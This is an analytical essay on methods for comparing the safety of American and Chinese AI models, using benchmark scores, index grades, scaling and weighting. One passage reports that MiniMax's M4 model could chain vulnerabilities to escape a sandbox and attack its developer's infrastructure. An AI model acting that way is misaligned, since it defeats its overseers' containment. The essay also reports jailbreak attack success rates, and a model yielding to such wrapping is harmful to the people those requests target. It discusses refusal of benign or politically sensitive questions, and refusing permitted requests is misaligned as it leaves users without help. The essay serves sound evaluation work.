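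They were close together because almost every model does well on four of the five tests. Kaiyom and colleagues warned in 2024 that the high scores at the top suggested saturation, meaning that a test is too easy to tell good models apart. A Stanford database of benchmark results now marks three of the tests as saturated, in AIMS's entries *SimpleSafetyTests*, *XSTest* and *Anthropic Red Team*. XSTest has 450 prompts, so R1's deficit of 0.022 amounts to about ten of them. On SimpleSafetyTests, one prompt counts for 0.01, which becomes 0.125 after scaling.

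Magnifying differences near the ceiling can be useful. A model that scores 0.99 falls short by 0.01 and one that scores 0.95 by 0.05, so the second may be failing five times as often. For someone who runs a chatbot with millions of users, that ratio could matter more than the four-point difference. One scale that reflects the ratio is log-odds, the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the score or failure rate. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional* (Pal, 2026) used log-odds to compare twelve models on plain harmful requests and on the same requests wrapped in published jailbreak prompts. The wrapping raised attack success by 7.6 to 59.0 percentage points, depending on the model. On the log-odds scale, the increases were much more similar, ranging from 1.7 to 2.9.

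But grading mistakes also distort results most when failure rates are small. If Pal's automated judge wrongly flagged more than about 1.8 percent of harmless replies, the best models' failures on plain requests could all be false alarms. Log-odds are also undefined at a perfect score, which GPT-5 and Claude both have on SimpleSafetyTests. Magnifying differences between nearly perfect scores therefore makes sense for a large test with accurate grading, but ten XSTest prompts graded by two language models are weak evidence for a gap of 0.55.

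### The same scores under the other methods

The other three methods give these results for the November 2025 scores:

| Method | US mean | R1 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.922 | 0.866 | US by 0.056 |
| Min-max scaling | 0.564 | 0.307 | US by 0.257 |
| z-scores | 0.125 | −0.626 | US by 0.751 standard deviations |
| Average rank (1 is best) | 3.28 | 4.60 | US by 1.32 places |
| Share of tests with at least 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.80 | R1 by 0.08 |
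| Share of tests with at least 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.60 | US by 0.12 |

The sizes in the last column can't be compared with one another because they use different units, such as ranking places and standard deviations. Their directions can be compared, and the direction changes once. With a pass mark of 0.95, R1 passes four of five tests (80%) and the American models pass 18 of 25 (72%), so DeepSeek comes out ahead. Raising the pass mark to 0.96 reverses the result, because R1's XSTest score, which FLI published to two decimals, is exactly 0.95. R1 then passes three tests (60%), while the American models still pass 18.

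A threshold produces this result because it doesn't measure how badly a model fails. R1's 0.47 on HarmBench counts the same as Claude's 0.92, so R1 can lose only one pass on its weakest test.

The OECD handbook warns that min-max scaling can give a tightly bunched indicator more influence than z-scores do. Here, z-scores would make the imbalance slightly worse, since an extra 0.01 on XSTest would count about as much as an extra 0.175 on HarmBench, compared with 0.145 under min-max scaling. Ranks ignore the size of differences, so falling from third to fourth has the same effect whether the gap is one prompt or fifty.

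### Newer results, with one strange zero

The July 2026 edition of the index has HELM Safety results from May 2026, this time with three Chinese models. It has none for Meta.

| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | Anthropic Red Team | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
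| Grok 4.3 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | 0.80 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3.6 Max (Alibaba) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Mistral Large | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

Gemini's BBQ score of 0.00 is hard to believe. BBQ questions have three possible answers, so a model that guessed at random would get about a third of them right. The most likely explanation is that Gemini answered in a format that the exact-match program couldn't read, and Mistral's 0.14 may have the same cause. The Future of Life Institute's average of 0.87 for Gemini excludes the zero, and including it would lower the average to 0.70. It would also cut the American models' lead over the Chinese ones from 0.055 (0.921 against 0.865) to 0.012 (0.877 against 0.865).

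Dropping BBQ for every model avoids the problem. On the other four tests, the American mean is 0.935 and the Chinese mean 0.879, again a gap of 0.056. Min-max scaling across those seven models gives:

(0.1042 ÷ 0.31 + 0.0475 ÷ 0.19 − 0.0492 ÷ 0.10 + 0.1208 ÷ 0.51) ÷ 4 = 0.083

The terms are the American leads on HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests, Anthropic Red Team and XSTest, each divided by the test's range. In November, scaling multiplied a gap of this size by almost five. In May the factor was one and a half, mainly because the Chinese models led on Anthropic Red Team, which had the narrowest range and was therefore magnified most. Scaling favours whichever country leads on the tests where the models' scores are close together, so it doesn't consistently favour either one.

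### Scores that depend on who else is in the group

Adding Mistral reduces the American lead over the Chinese models from 0.083 to 0.049, even though Mistral is neither American nor Chinese and none of the other models' answers has changed. Mistral scores 0.47 on HarmBench, far below DeepSeek's 0.68, the lowest score among the other seven models. Including it widens the HarmBench range from 0.31 to 0.52, which raises the scaled score of every other model except the two at the top. DeepSeek's rises from 0 to 0.40 and Claude's from 0.84 to 0.90.

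The effect can be much larger. For readers who want a single number, Pal rescales four measures from 0 to 100 across the twelve models and combines them with a geometric mean, in a way that counts attack success twice. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 100, even though it carried out 9.4 percent of the harmful requests when they were wrapped in jailbreak prompts. Pal uses the composite only as a description and points out that the best model on each measure gets 100 by construction.

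Pal also reports the attack success rates, so anyone can redo the scaling for a different group. The next table does this for wrapped requests, first with all twelve models, then with the six larger ones, and then with those six minus Mixtral, an older model from Mistral:

| Model | Attack success | All twelve | Six larger models | Without Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.4% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
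| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.0% | 96 | 92 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.6% | 95 | 90 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.4% | 93 | 87 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.4% | 87 | 75 | 0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 41.0% | 49 | 0 | not included |

Llama's score falls from 87 to 0 even though its attack success rate stays at 17.4 percent. In the last column, the two Chinese models average 64 and the three American ones 50, which puts China ahead by about 14 points. Their attack success rates differ by only 1.1 percentage points, at 12.3 percent for the Chinese models and 13.4 percent for the American ones. Pal's error range for DeepSeek-V3 alone is 9.2 to 15.6 percent.

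Removing a model changes the others' scores more when its attack success rate is far from the next model's. Qwen2.5-0.5B is the weakest of the twelve, with an attack success rate of 70.8 percent, but removing it hardly changes the larger models' scores because the next-weakest model is at 65.6 percent. Removing Mixtral matters so much because none of the other larger models has a rate close to its 41 percent. At the other end of the scale, removing Gemini 2.5 Pro would raise DeepSeek-V3's score to 100.

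Scaling can't change which country leads on a single test, because it divides the gap between their scores by a positive number. When several tests are combined, though, a test's gap counts for less the wider that test's range is. If different countries lead on different tests, a new extreme score on one test can therefore change which country has the higher total.

### What a letter grade hides

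FLI avoids this dependence by having reviewers grade against absolute standards, but how it rounds scores affects the letters firms receive. A firm seems to get the highest letter whose point value its score reaches. Anthropic's 2.66, for example, is a C+ because B- begins at 2.7. FLI doesn't state this rule, but it fits all 24 pairs of scores and letters in the three most recent editions, starting with the seven in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). Rounding to the nearest letter would change 13 of the 24 grades. OpenAI's 2.28, which is a C in FLI's table and in Axios's report, would be a C+.

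On this reading, most letters cover a band of 0.3 or 0.4 points and an F covers 0.7. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic (2.67) and OpenAI (2.31) both got a C+ despite being 0.36 points apart, while DeepSeek (1.02) got a D and Alibaba (0.98) got a D- despite being only 0.04 points apart.

The wide F band can distort a national comparison. In July 2025 both Chinese firms had an F. An analyst who had only the letters and converted them back to points would give China an average of 0 and the five American firms an average of 1.60. The actual scores average 0.495 for the Chinese firms and 1.758 for the American firms, so using the letters widens the gap from 1.26 to 1.60. A year later the two methods give almost the same gap (1.05 from the letters and 1.04 from the scores), because by then an American firm had an F too, and only one of the three Chinese firms did.

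Averaging letter grades also assumes that equal steps in points are equal steps in safety. Domínguez-Torreiro cautions that when categories only have an order, their mean may not have much meaning. On FLI's scale, moving a firm from F to D- adds 0.7 points, while moving it from D- to D adds 0.3. These values come from the American school system, which was not designed to measure catastrophic risk. The first step may still be worth more than twice the second. For risk assessment, FLI's sheet describes an F as no credible assessment and a D as a fragmented one, and going from nothing to something could well be the bigger change.

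### Who chooses the standard

Relative scales, such as min-max scaling or ranks, are fine for some purposes. A buyer picking one model from a short list only needs to know which is best. *TML-Bench* (2026), a leaderboard for AI agents that do data science, gives the best model in each setting a 1 and the worst a 0, which is reasonable for ranking the entrants.

Claims about national safety usually need more than a relative scale. Saying that Chinese models are catching up, or that American models are safe enough to release, requires a scale that doesn't change when a firm joins or leaves the comparison. A relative scale also can't show a general improvement. If every model's failure rate fell by half, the min-max scores would stay the same.

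A fixed standard solves both problems, but someone has to choose it, and the 0.95 and 0.96 pass marks above show how much the choice can matter. Developers also have to choose standards in their own testing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes scaling each result between a lower and an upper reference score. The developers raised the upper reference as stronger models appeared, and aggregate scores are directly comparable only when they use the same references. For measures that have no maximum, the *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which rates benchmarks themselves, sets a ceiling 25 percent above the best result so far. It calls that figure an operational choice, not a theoretical optimum.

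Fixing the pass mark isn't enough if the test can change. In tests by Kaiyom and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, scored 0.913 on HarmBench, which would clear a pass mark of 0.9. It scored 0.625 when they added automatically generated jailbreak text to the prompts.

Standards can also favour a country. FLI's information-sharing grade depends partly on whether a firm reports to the G7's AI process and has signed the EU's code of practice, and China belongs to neither the G7 nor the EU. A comparison based on China's GB/T 45654-2025, a security standard for generative AI, would favour China, because Chinese providers already use its methods for the security assessments that regulators require.

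This objection is serious, but it doesn't favour relative scales, because they have a standard too. With min-max scaling, the best and worst models in the group set the standard, and nobody has to defend that choice. If an analyst states a pass mark of 0.95, critics can at least dispute it and rerun the comparison at 0.96.

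## Combining several safety measures into one score

Once several measures share a scale, an analyst has to decide how far a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. This depends partly on the formula and the weights. The number of questions on each topic and the language they are written in also act as weights, though this often goes unnoticed.

### Three formulas

Suppose a model has scores x₁ to xₙ, with weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1. Three common ways to combine the scores are:

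weighted arithmetic mean = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

weighted geometric mean = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ

minimum = the lowest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ

With two equally weighted scores, the geometric mean is the square root of their product.

In an invented example, model P refuses 90 percent of plainly harmful requests but withstands only 40 percent of jailbreak attempts. Model Q scores 60 percent on both measures. The last two columns show P's combined score if its developer improves one measure or the other by 10 points.

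| Rule | P (90, 40) | Q (60, 60) | Ahead | P with 10 more on refusals | P with 10 more on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 65 | 60 | P by 5 | 70 | 70 |
| Geometric mean | 60 | 60 | Tie | 63 | 67 |
| Minimum | 40 | 60 | Q by 20 | 40 | 50 |

Under the arithmetic mean, P's developer gains as much from improving the strong measure as from improving the weak one by the same amount. Under the geometric mean, it gains more from improving the weak measure, and under the minimum, it gains only from improving the weak measure.

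The arithmetic mean makes sense when the measures concern separate harms, such as biased answers and leaked personal data, because reducing either one reduces the total harm. The minimum suits P and Q better. Someone who is refused dangerous instructions can try a jailbreak next, so P's 90 gives little protection against a persistent attacker.

With a geometric mean, a single zero makes the whole score zero. This is a problem with min-max scaling, which gives the lowest scorer on each test a 0. DeepSeek's R1 had a 0 on two of the scaled HELM Safety tests from November 2025, so the geometric mean of its scaled scores would be 0, as would those of Llama 4 Maverick and Grok-4.

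An analyst can also keep the arithmetic mean and limit compensation with veto thresholds or bounds on the weights. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) describes the weighted mean as fully compensatory unless the analyst adds one of these. A veto threshold of 50 on each measure would disqualify P no matter how well it scored on refusals.

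### Weights and influence

Some analysts get their weights from experts. For *AI Development and Innovation*, a comparison of American and Chinese models, Li, Jiang and Liu (2025) asked nine experts to divide 100 points among language ability, subject knowledge and safety. They used the averages as weights, which were 40.56 for language ability, 32.22 for subject knowledge and 27.22 for safety.

In a weighted arithmetic mean, the ratio of two weights is the number of points on one indicator that make up for a one-point loss on the other. If refusals have a weight of 0.6 and jailbreak resistance 0.4, a model that loses one point on refusals needs 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 more points on jailbreak resistance to keep the same overall score. But people tend to read weights as the share of the result that each indicator determines. That share also depends on how widely the scores vary and how strongly they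 are correlated.

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) show in *Ratings and rankings* that indicators with equal weights can have unequal influence on an index. In their invented example, a university dean gives publications, teaching and administrative work a weight of one third each. They measure each indicator's influence by its squared correlation with the final index, which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the three indicators are unrelated, but publications have seven times the variance of each of the other two. The squared correlation is then 7/9, or 0.78, for publications and 1/9, or 0.11, for each of the others. (The paper prints 1/63 for the others, but its formula gives 1/9.) Publications therefore have seven times the influence of teaching, despite their equal weights.

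The dean could convert everything to z-scores, which would equalise the variances but leave the correlations unchanged. If teaching and administrative work correlate at 0.7, each has a squared correlation of 0.66 with the index, compared with only 0.23 for publications. Faculty who focus on research could fairly complain that the index neglects it.

Paruolo and colleagues then examined six real indices, including the Human Development Index and two university rankings. The stated weights hardly ever matched the indicators' influence. In many cases, because of the correlations between indicators, the developers could not have given them the announced importance without making some weights negative.

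*Purely analytic composites* (2026) offers an algebraic method for building an index in which each standardised indicator contributes the intended share of the variance. Its results, like those of min-max scaling, would depend on which models are in the group. Principal component analysis goes further and derives the weights from the data, usually giving the most weight to indicators that vary widely and move together. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* points out that these weights reflect how much the indicators vary rather than how much they matter.

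A gap between weight and influence can be deliberate. An analyst may give a large weight to a test that every model now passes, such as refusing to help build a bomb, in case a future model fails it.

### Counting the same thing twice

*Should policy makers trust composite indices?* (2020) recommends avoiding indicators that correlate strongly, because they add redundancy. Two of the measures in Pal's jailbreak study correlate almost perfectly, at 0.996 across the twelve models. One is the attack success rate on wrapped requests, and the other is the uplift, meaning how many percentage points higher that rate is than the rate for plain requests.

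Uplift correlates so highly with the wrapped rate because it is the wrapped rate minus the plain rate, and subtracting the plain rate changes little. The plain rates are fairly low, ranging from 1.8 to 16.8 percent, while the wrapped rates range from 9.4 to 70.8 percent. An analyst who gave equal weight to wrapped attacks, uplift and incoherent replies would in effect give jailbreaks two thirds of the weight.

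The uplift can also make a far more dangerous model look safer. A model that carried out 60 percent of plain requests and 65 percent of wrapped ones would have an uplift of 5 points, compared with 7.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Two measures can be correlated without double counting. Firms that test their models carefully may also write better safety policies, and an analyst could reasonably want to credit both. But the uplift is calculated from the attack rate itself, so including both in the score counts the attack rate twice.

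### How item counts decide a national ranking

*ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from China, shows how much a national result can depend on the number of questions of each kind. It tested nine models for use in education. Three are American (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash). Four are general-purpose Chinese models (two versions of DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro). The other two, InnoSpark-235B and Safe-InnoSpark, are Chinese models specialised for education.

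The safety module has 1,000 items in five families:

- Refusal (250 items) consists of requests that a model should decline.
- Safe guidance (250) consists of harmful requests that a teacher should redirect constructively.
- Benign answering (250) consists of legitimate questions that look sensitive.
- Teaching safety (150) asks models to pick all the acceptable options in a classroom situation. An incomplete answer gets half credit, and an answer with any wrong option gets none.
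- Adversarial safety (100) consists of jailbreak-style prompts.

Jiang and colleagues average over items, so a family's share of the items is its weight. The two smaller families come from an earlier benchmark and the three larger ones are new, which means that the weights partly follow where the questions came from. These are the results in percent:

| Model | Refusal (25%) | Safe guidance (25%) | Benign answering (25%) | Teaching safety (15%) | Adversarial safety (10%) | Safety module |
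|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.0 | 99.3 | 100 | 59.3 | 67.6 | 89.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 56.7 | 70.5 | 89.5 |
| Safe-InnoSpark | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 37.7 | 72.8 | 87.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94.7 | 97.3 | 100 | 58.7 | 43.0 | 86.1 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 61.1 | 100 | 100 | 51.7 | 100 | 83.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.4 | 98.0 | 100 | 49.0 | 90.2 | 78.5 |
| InnoSpark-235B | 75.4 | 90.0 | 100 | 40.0 | 56.2 | 78.0 |
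| GPT-5.4 | 39.5 | 100 | 100 | 44.7 | 100 | 76.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.0 | 83.9 | 100 | 55.3 | 54.2 | 70.2 |

Four of the six Chinese models refuse 94.7 to 99.7 percent of the items they should refuse, while the American models refuse 39.5 to 50.4 percent. The other two Chinese models, Doubao and InnoSpark-235B, fall in between. The Chinese models also answer nearly all the benign questions, so they aren't simply refusing everything.

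Adversarial safety scores divide the models less neatly by country. GPT-5.4 and Claude do very well and most of the Chinese models do much worse, but the Chinese model Doubao matches GPT-5.4's perfect score, and the American model Gemini is second from last.

The next table compares the four general-purpose Chinese models with the three American ones. (The group means, gaps and break-even weights for ELBench are own arithmetic from unrounded values.)

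| Family | Weight | Chinese mean | US mean | Chinese lead | Contribution to the module gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 25% | 88.0 | 44.0 | 44.0 | 11.0 |
| Safe guidance | 25% | 98.8 | 94.0 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Benign answering | 25% | 99.6 | 100.0 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Teaching safety | 15% | 56.6 | 49.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Adversarial safety | 10% | 70.3 | 81.5 | −11.2 | −1.1 |
| Whole module | 100% | 87.1 | 75.1 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

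Refusal accounts for 11 of the 12 points. It also influences the ranking far more than one would expect from its 25 percent weight. Across the nine models, its squared correlation with the module score is 0.80, compared with less than 0.01 for adversarial safety.

An analyst who cares more about jailbreaks could raise the weight of adversarial safety and keep the other four families in their present proportions. On those four together, the Chinese models lead by (11.0 + 1.2 − 0.1 + 1.0) ÷ 0.9 = 14.6 points. If adversarial safety has weight a, the countries tie when

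11.2a = 14.6(1 − a), so a = 14.6 ÷ 25.8 = 0.57

The American models would come out ahead only if the weight on adversarial safety rose from 10 percent to 57 percent. Adding the two education models to the Chinese side lowers the break-even weight to 50 percent.

The analyst could instead move weight directly from refusal to adversarial safety. These two families together have 35 percent of the weight, and the other three contribute 2.1 points to the Chinese lead. If refusal has weight r, the countries tie when 44.0r + 2.1 = 11.2(0.35 − r), so refusal would have to drop to about 3 percent and adversarial safety rise to 32 percent. If the analyst leaves refusal out and weights the other four families equally, the Chinese models lead by less than a tenth of a point.

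Moderate changes to the weights don't reverse the order, but nearly all of the lead comes from one kind of question. Someone worried mainly about determined attackers might accept a weight of 57 percent for adversarial safety, though the evidence for an American lead on that measure is weak. With 100 items, sampling error alone is about 9 points either way for a model that scores 70 percent. Replacing Gemini or Doubao with another model could also change the averages a lot.

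Changing the formula doesn't reverse the order either. A geometric mean with the same weights widens the Chinese lead to 14.4 points, because it penalises the American models' low refusal scores more heavily. Scoring each model by its worst family narrows the lead to 9.2 points.

The lead does disappear in ELBench's overall score, which gives equal weight to four modules: safety, general capability, basic teaching and pedagogical judgement. The American models average 83.2 overall and the four Chinese models 82.9. The average hides that models with higher safety scores tend to score lower on basic teaching (the correlation across the nine models is −0.83). Basic teaching has only 45 items, so each counts as much as 22 safety items. For this reason, Jiang and colleagues treat the module scores as their main results, and they found the top six overall scores statistically indistinguishable.

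### What the questions are about

Some of the refusal items cover harms that developers in most countries want models to avoid, such as privacy violations, illegal activity and dangerous instructions. The rest cover what Jiang and colleagues call region-specific normative content, which includes state governance, core values, and ethnic and religious matters. The Chinese models refuse more of both, but the gap is 28.9 percentage points larger on the region-specific items (95 percent confidence interval 18.8 to 38.5).

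That figure makes it possible to estimate the lead on universal harms alone. If u is that lead and s is the share of refusal items that are region-specific, then u + 28.9s = 44.0. With an even split between universal and region-specific items, u is 44.0 − 14.5 = 29.5 points. If almost all the items were region-specific, it would be about 15. Scoring refusal only on universal harms would cut the Chinese lead on the whole module from 12.0 to 8.4 points in the first case and to 4.8 in the second. Politically sensitive topics therefore explain only part of the lead.

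The result changes more if the analyst counts refusing region-specific questions as a fault. An American school might well want a model to explain how China is governed. The Chinese models would then lead by 29.5 points on universal harms and trail by 58.4 on region-specific items, which averages to −14.5 for the refusal family if the two groups have equal weight. The other four families add 1.0 point to the Chinese lead, so the module gap becomes 0.25 × (−14.5) + 1.0 = −2.6, and the American models move ahead. This probably overstates the effect, because some of the ethnic and religious items may contain abuse that an American school would also want refused. Still, changing the desired answer on an eighth of the module's items would reverse the national order without changing any weights.

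The choice of topics can affect a comparison even when everyone agrees that a model should refuse. Pal gave equal weight to five categories of harm, with 80 prompts in each. When the prompts were wrapped in jailbreaks, DeepSeek-V3 carried out 14.8 percent of the cybercrime requests and Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out 9.2 percent. For requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, DeepSeek's rate was lower, at 6.3 percent to Gemini's 8.1 percent. More cybercrime questions would therefore favour Gemini and more weapons questions would favour DeepSeek, although 80 prompts per category are too few to establish either difference.

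### Which language the test is in

Pal's jailbreak prompts were all in English, which is itself a weighting decision. If a share q of a test's weight goes to Chinese-language prompts, then

combined score = q × score in Chinese + (1 − q) × score in English

and a test conducted only in English sets q to 0.

Li and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Hong Kong, tested models with more than 200 safety prompts each in English and Chinese. In English, the safest models were Meta's LLaMA 2, Google's Gemini Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and the best Chinese models ranked in the middle. In Chinese, Baidu's Ernie-Bot 4 had the highest safety score, followed closely by GPT-4 Turbo. Which country's model ranks first therefore depends on which language's results a reader sees.

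The two tests differed in more than language. Each had its own set of prompts and its own graders, 12 native-level English speakers for one and 15 native Chinese speakers for the other. The English test covered 16 models and the Chinese test covered 14. LLaMA 2, one of the leaders in English, was replaced in the Chinese test by a version that Baidu had adapted for Chinese. All of the models date from before mid-2024. The study is good evidence that a ranking from one language may not hold in another, but it can't show how today's models compare. That would require translating a single set of prompts and giving both versions to the same current models.

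The right value of q depends on who uses the models. An American company that serves English-speaking customers with a Qwen model should care mostly about the English results. A claim about how safe AI is for people in China should be based mostly on the Chinese-language results.

### Where the American lead in the FLI index comes from

The Future of Life Institute publishes only letter grades for its six equally weighted domains, so an analyst can only estimate the national gap in each one. The bottom of each letter's band gives a rough value. For current harms, the five American firms, counting Google DeepMind as American, have a B-, two Cs, a D- and an F:

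(2.7 + 2.0 + 2.0 + 0.7 + 0) ÷ 5 = 1.48

The three Chinese firms have two C-s and a D-, which gives (1.7 + 1.7 + 0.7) ÷ 3 = 1.37. The last column of the table shows the smallest and largest American lead that the letters allow. (All figures are own arithmetic from the July 2026 grades.)

| Domain | US mean | Chinese mean | US lead | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.78 | 0 | 1.78 | 1.08 to 2.16 |
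| Safety frameworks | 1.94 | 0.47 | 1.47 | 1.04 to 1.79 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.60 | 0.23 | 1.37 | 0.80 to 1.77 |
| Information sharing | 2.20 | 0.90 | 1.30 | 1.00 to 1.64 |
| Existential safety | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.02 to 1.22 |
| Current harms | 1.48 | 1.37 | 0.11 | −0.19 to 0.49 |

The American firms are ahead in five domains whatever the exact scores are. On current harms, the letters don't settle which country leads.

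Even in the case most favourable to China, current harms would need more than about 87% of the weight to reverse the overall result. The American lead in the published overall scores is 1.784 − 0.74 = 1.044. If the Chinese firms led by 0.19 on current harms, the American lead in the other five domains would average (6 × 1.044 + 0.19) ÷ 5 = 1.29. The countries would then tie if current harms had a weight of 1.29 ÷ (1.29 + 0.19) = 0.87.

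The six domains aren't independent pieces of evidence. Across the nine firms, the grades for risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing correlate at 0.93 to 0.95 (own calculation, using the bottom of each grade band). Diligent firms may simply do well in every domain, but some of the criteria also overlap directly. Information sharing has an indicator for joining the safety commitments made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and FLI's reviewers also gave firms without a safety framework some credit in the frameworks domain for signing such commitments. Z.ai and Alibaba got a little more credit in that domain for having dedicated safety teams, which helps explain why they received a D- and DeepSeek an F.

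Scoring each firm by its lowest domain grade would turn the index into a measure of existential safety, because no firm has a lower letter grade in any other domain. The American lead would then be about 0.72. A geometric mean would be of little use with these grades because, if an F counts as zero, six of the nine firms would score zero overall, including Meta and all three Chinese firms.

### Disclosure or safety?

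The Chinese firms do about as well as the American ones on current harms, the domain with the most measured results, and much worse in the domains that mainly grade what companies do and publish. One explanation is that these domains reward Western forms of disclosure, as FLI cautioned in 2025. The information-sharing indicators include the Seoul, G7 and EU commitments and endorsement of a 2025 statement against building superintelligence. In the governance domain, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek and Z.ai, while others noted that neither firm had reported cases of whistleblower retaliation.

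The opposing view is that a company's processes matter most for the risks that benchmarks can't yet show. Test scores can't show how a company would handle a loss of control that has never happened. Outsiders can only check whether the company looks for dangerous capabilities, what results would make it stop, and who has the authority to halt a release. FLI calls benchmark performance a floor and says that its current-harms domain probably understates the extent of harm.

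Neither view fits all the evidence. The French company Mistral has an F in four of the five process domains, and xAI has an F in both governance and existential safety, so these domains don't simply reward Western firms. But good process grades don't guarantee good conduct. The reviewers found that whistleblowing records at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba didn't match the companies' policies, and that the four leading American firms had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause development.

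The current harms domain isn't a neutral measure of outcomes either. The reviewers marked down OpenAI and Google DeepMind for lawsuits over self-harm and wrongful deaths, and xAI for sexualised images of real people, including minors. Firms with more users have more opportunities for such incidents, which lawsuits and investigative reporting make public. The near-tie in this domain may therefore be somewhat too harsh on the American firms.

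The objection about Western disclosure is most convincing for information sharing and governance, but removing both domains hardly changes the gap. Using the bottom of each band, the American lead averages 1.13 across all six domains and (1.78 + 1.47 + 0.72 + 0.11) ÷ 4 = 1.02 across the other four. To explain most of the gap this way, a critic would also have to reject risk assessment and safety frameworks. That is harder to justify because risk assessment covers practices that are useful in any country, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, bringing in outside testers and paying people to report flaws. A Chinese firm's F may still be due more to withholding information than to neglecting safety.

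Some Chinese firms have recently published evidence of this kind. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the start-up MiniMax found in testing that its new M4 model could chain vulnerabilities to escape a sandbox and attack the company's own infrastructure. MiniMax strengthened its internal defences and restricted some of M4's capabilities in the public release. FLI doesn't grade MiniMax, so this evidence doesn't affect the Chinese average.

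## Combining safety with capability

Refusal rates, jailbreak results and company grades don't measure how much a model could help someone who got past its safeguards. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had the worst record in Pal's jailbreak study, is a tiny model with about half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and would be little help to anyone planning an attack. A far stronger model that refuses 95 percent of harmful requests could do more damage by answering the other 5 percent.

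American and Chinese models differ in capability as well as safety, so an analyst comparing how dangerous they are has to account for both. There are several ways to do this, and the choice can change which country's AI appears safer.

### Formulas for risk

In an invented example, country A's model scores 90 out of 100 on tests of dangerous capabilities and 80 on safety. Country B's model scores 50 and 70. In every row except the first, a lower number means less risk.

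| Measure | Country A | Country B | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score alone | 80 | 70 | A |
| Capability − safety | 10 | −20 | B |
| Capability ÷ safety | 1.13 | 0.71 | B |
| Capability × (100 − safety) ÷ 100 | 18 | 15 | B |
| √capability × (100 − safety) ÷ 100 | 1.9 | 2.1 | A |
| 100 − safety, if capability is at least 60 (otherwise 0) | 20 | 0 | B |
| 100 − safety, if capability is at least 40 (otherwise 0) | 20 | 30 | A |

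Subtracting safety from capability requires an exchange rate between the two. If each point of capability counts as k points of safety, the countries tie when 90k − 80 = 50k − 70, so k = 0.25. If k is lower than that, A is rated safer. Dividing capability by safety can be misleading when scores are low. A nearly useless model with a capability of 5 and a safety score of 1 would get a ratio of 5, which would rate it more than four times as risky as A's model.

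Multiplication is easier to justify. If 100 minus the safety score is the percentage of harmful requests that a model carries out, and the capability score stands for the damage each of those requests does, then the product is the average damage per harmful request. The second assumption is the weak one, because a model that scores 90 on a test doesn't necessarily do 1.8 times as much damage as one that scores 50. If damage grows only with the square root of the score, A is safer. If it grows faster than the score, which seems plausible for attacks where many steps in a row have to succeed, B's advantage gets larger.

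The product also describes a single request, but a determined attacker will keep trying. If attempts are independent, the probability that the model complies at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89 for A and 1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 0.97 for B. These probabilities are so close that the result now depends almost entirely on capability (0.89 × 90 = 80 for A against 0.97 × 50 = 49 for B).

Safeguards that users can remove should count for less. One way to allow for this is to multiply the safety score by a factor β between 0 and 1:

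risk = capability × (1 − β × safety ÷ 100)

Suppose A's model is closed, with β = 1, and B's is open-weight, with β = 0.6. A's risk stays at 18, but B's rises from 15 to 50 × (1 − 0.42) = 29. A is safer whenever B's β is below about 0.91. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight and most leading American ones are closed, so an analyst's opinion about how easily people can remove safeguards could determine which country's AI is rated safer.

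Multiplication also needs a capability scale with a meaningful zero, which some popular scales lack. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Google's Gemini 3 Pro has 153.99 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has 145.28, a ratio of only 1.06. With the invented safety scores of 80 and 70, the product gives risks of 30.8 and 43.6 (own arithmetic). Capability would hardly affect the result because of where the scale starts.

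A threshold avoids that problem. The reasoning is that a model's refusals matter little until it can give an attacker something a search engine wouldn't, and matter a great deal after that. DeepSeek's tiered risk policy works roughly this way. But the threshold is hard to choose, and in the example, lowering it from 60 to 40 makes A the safer country.

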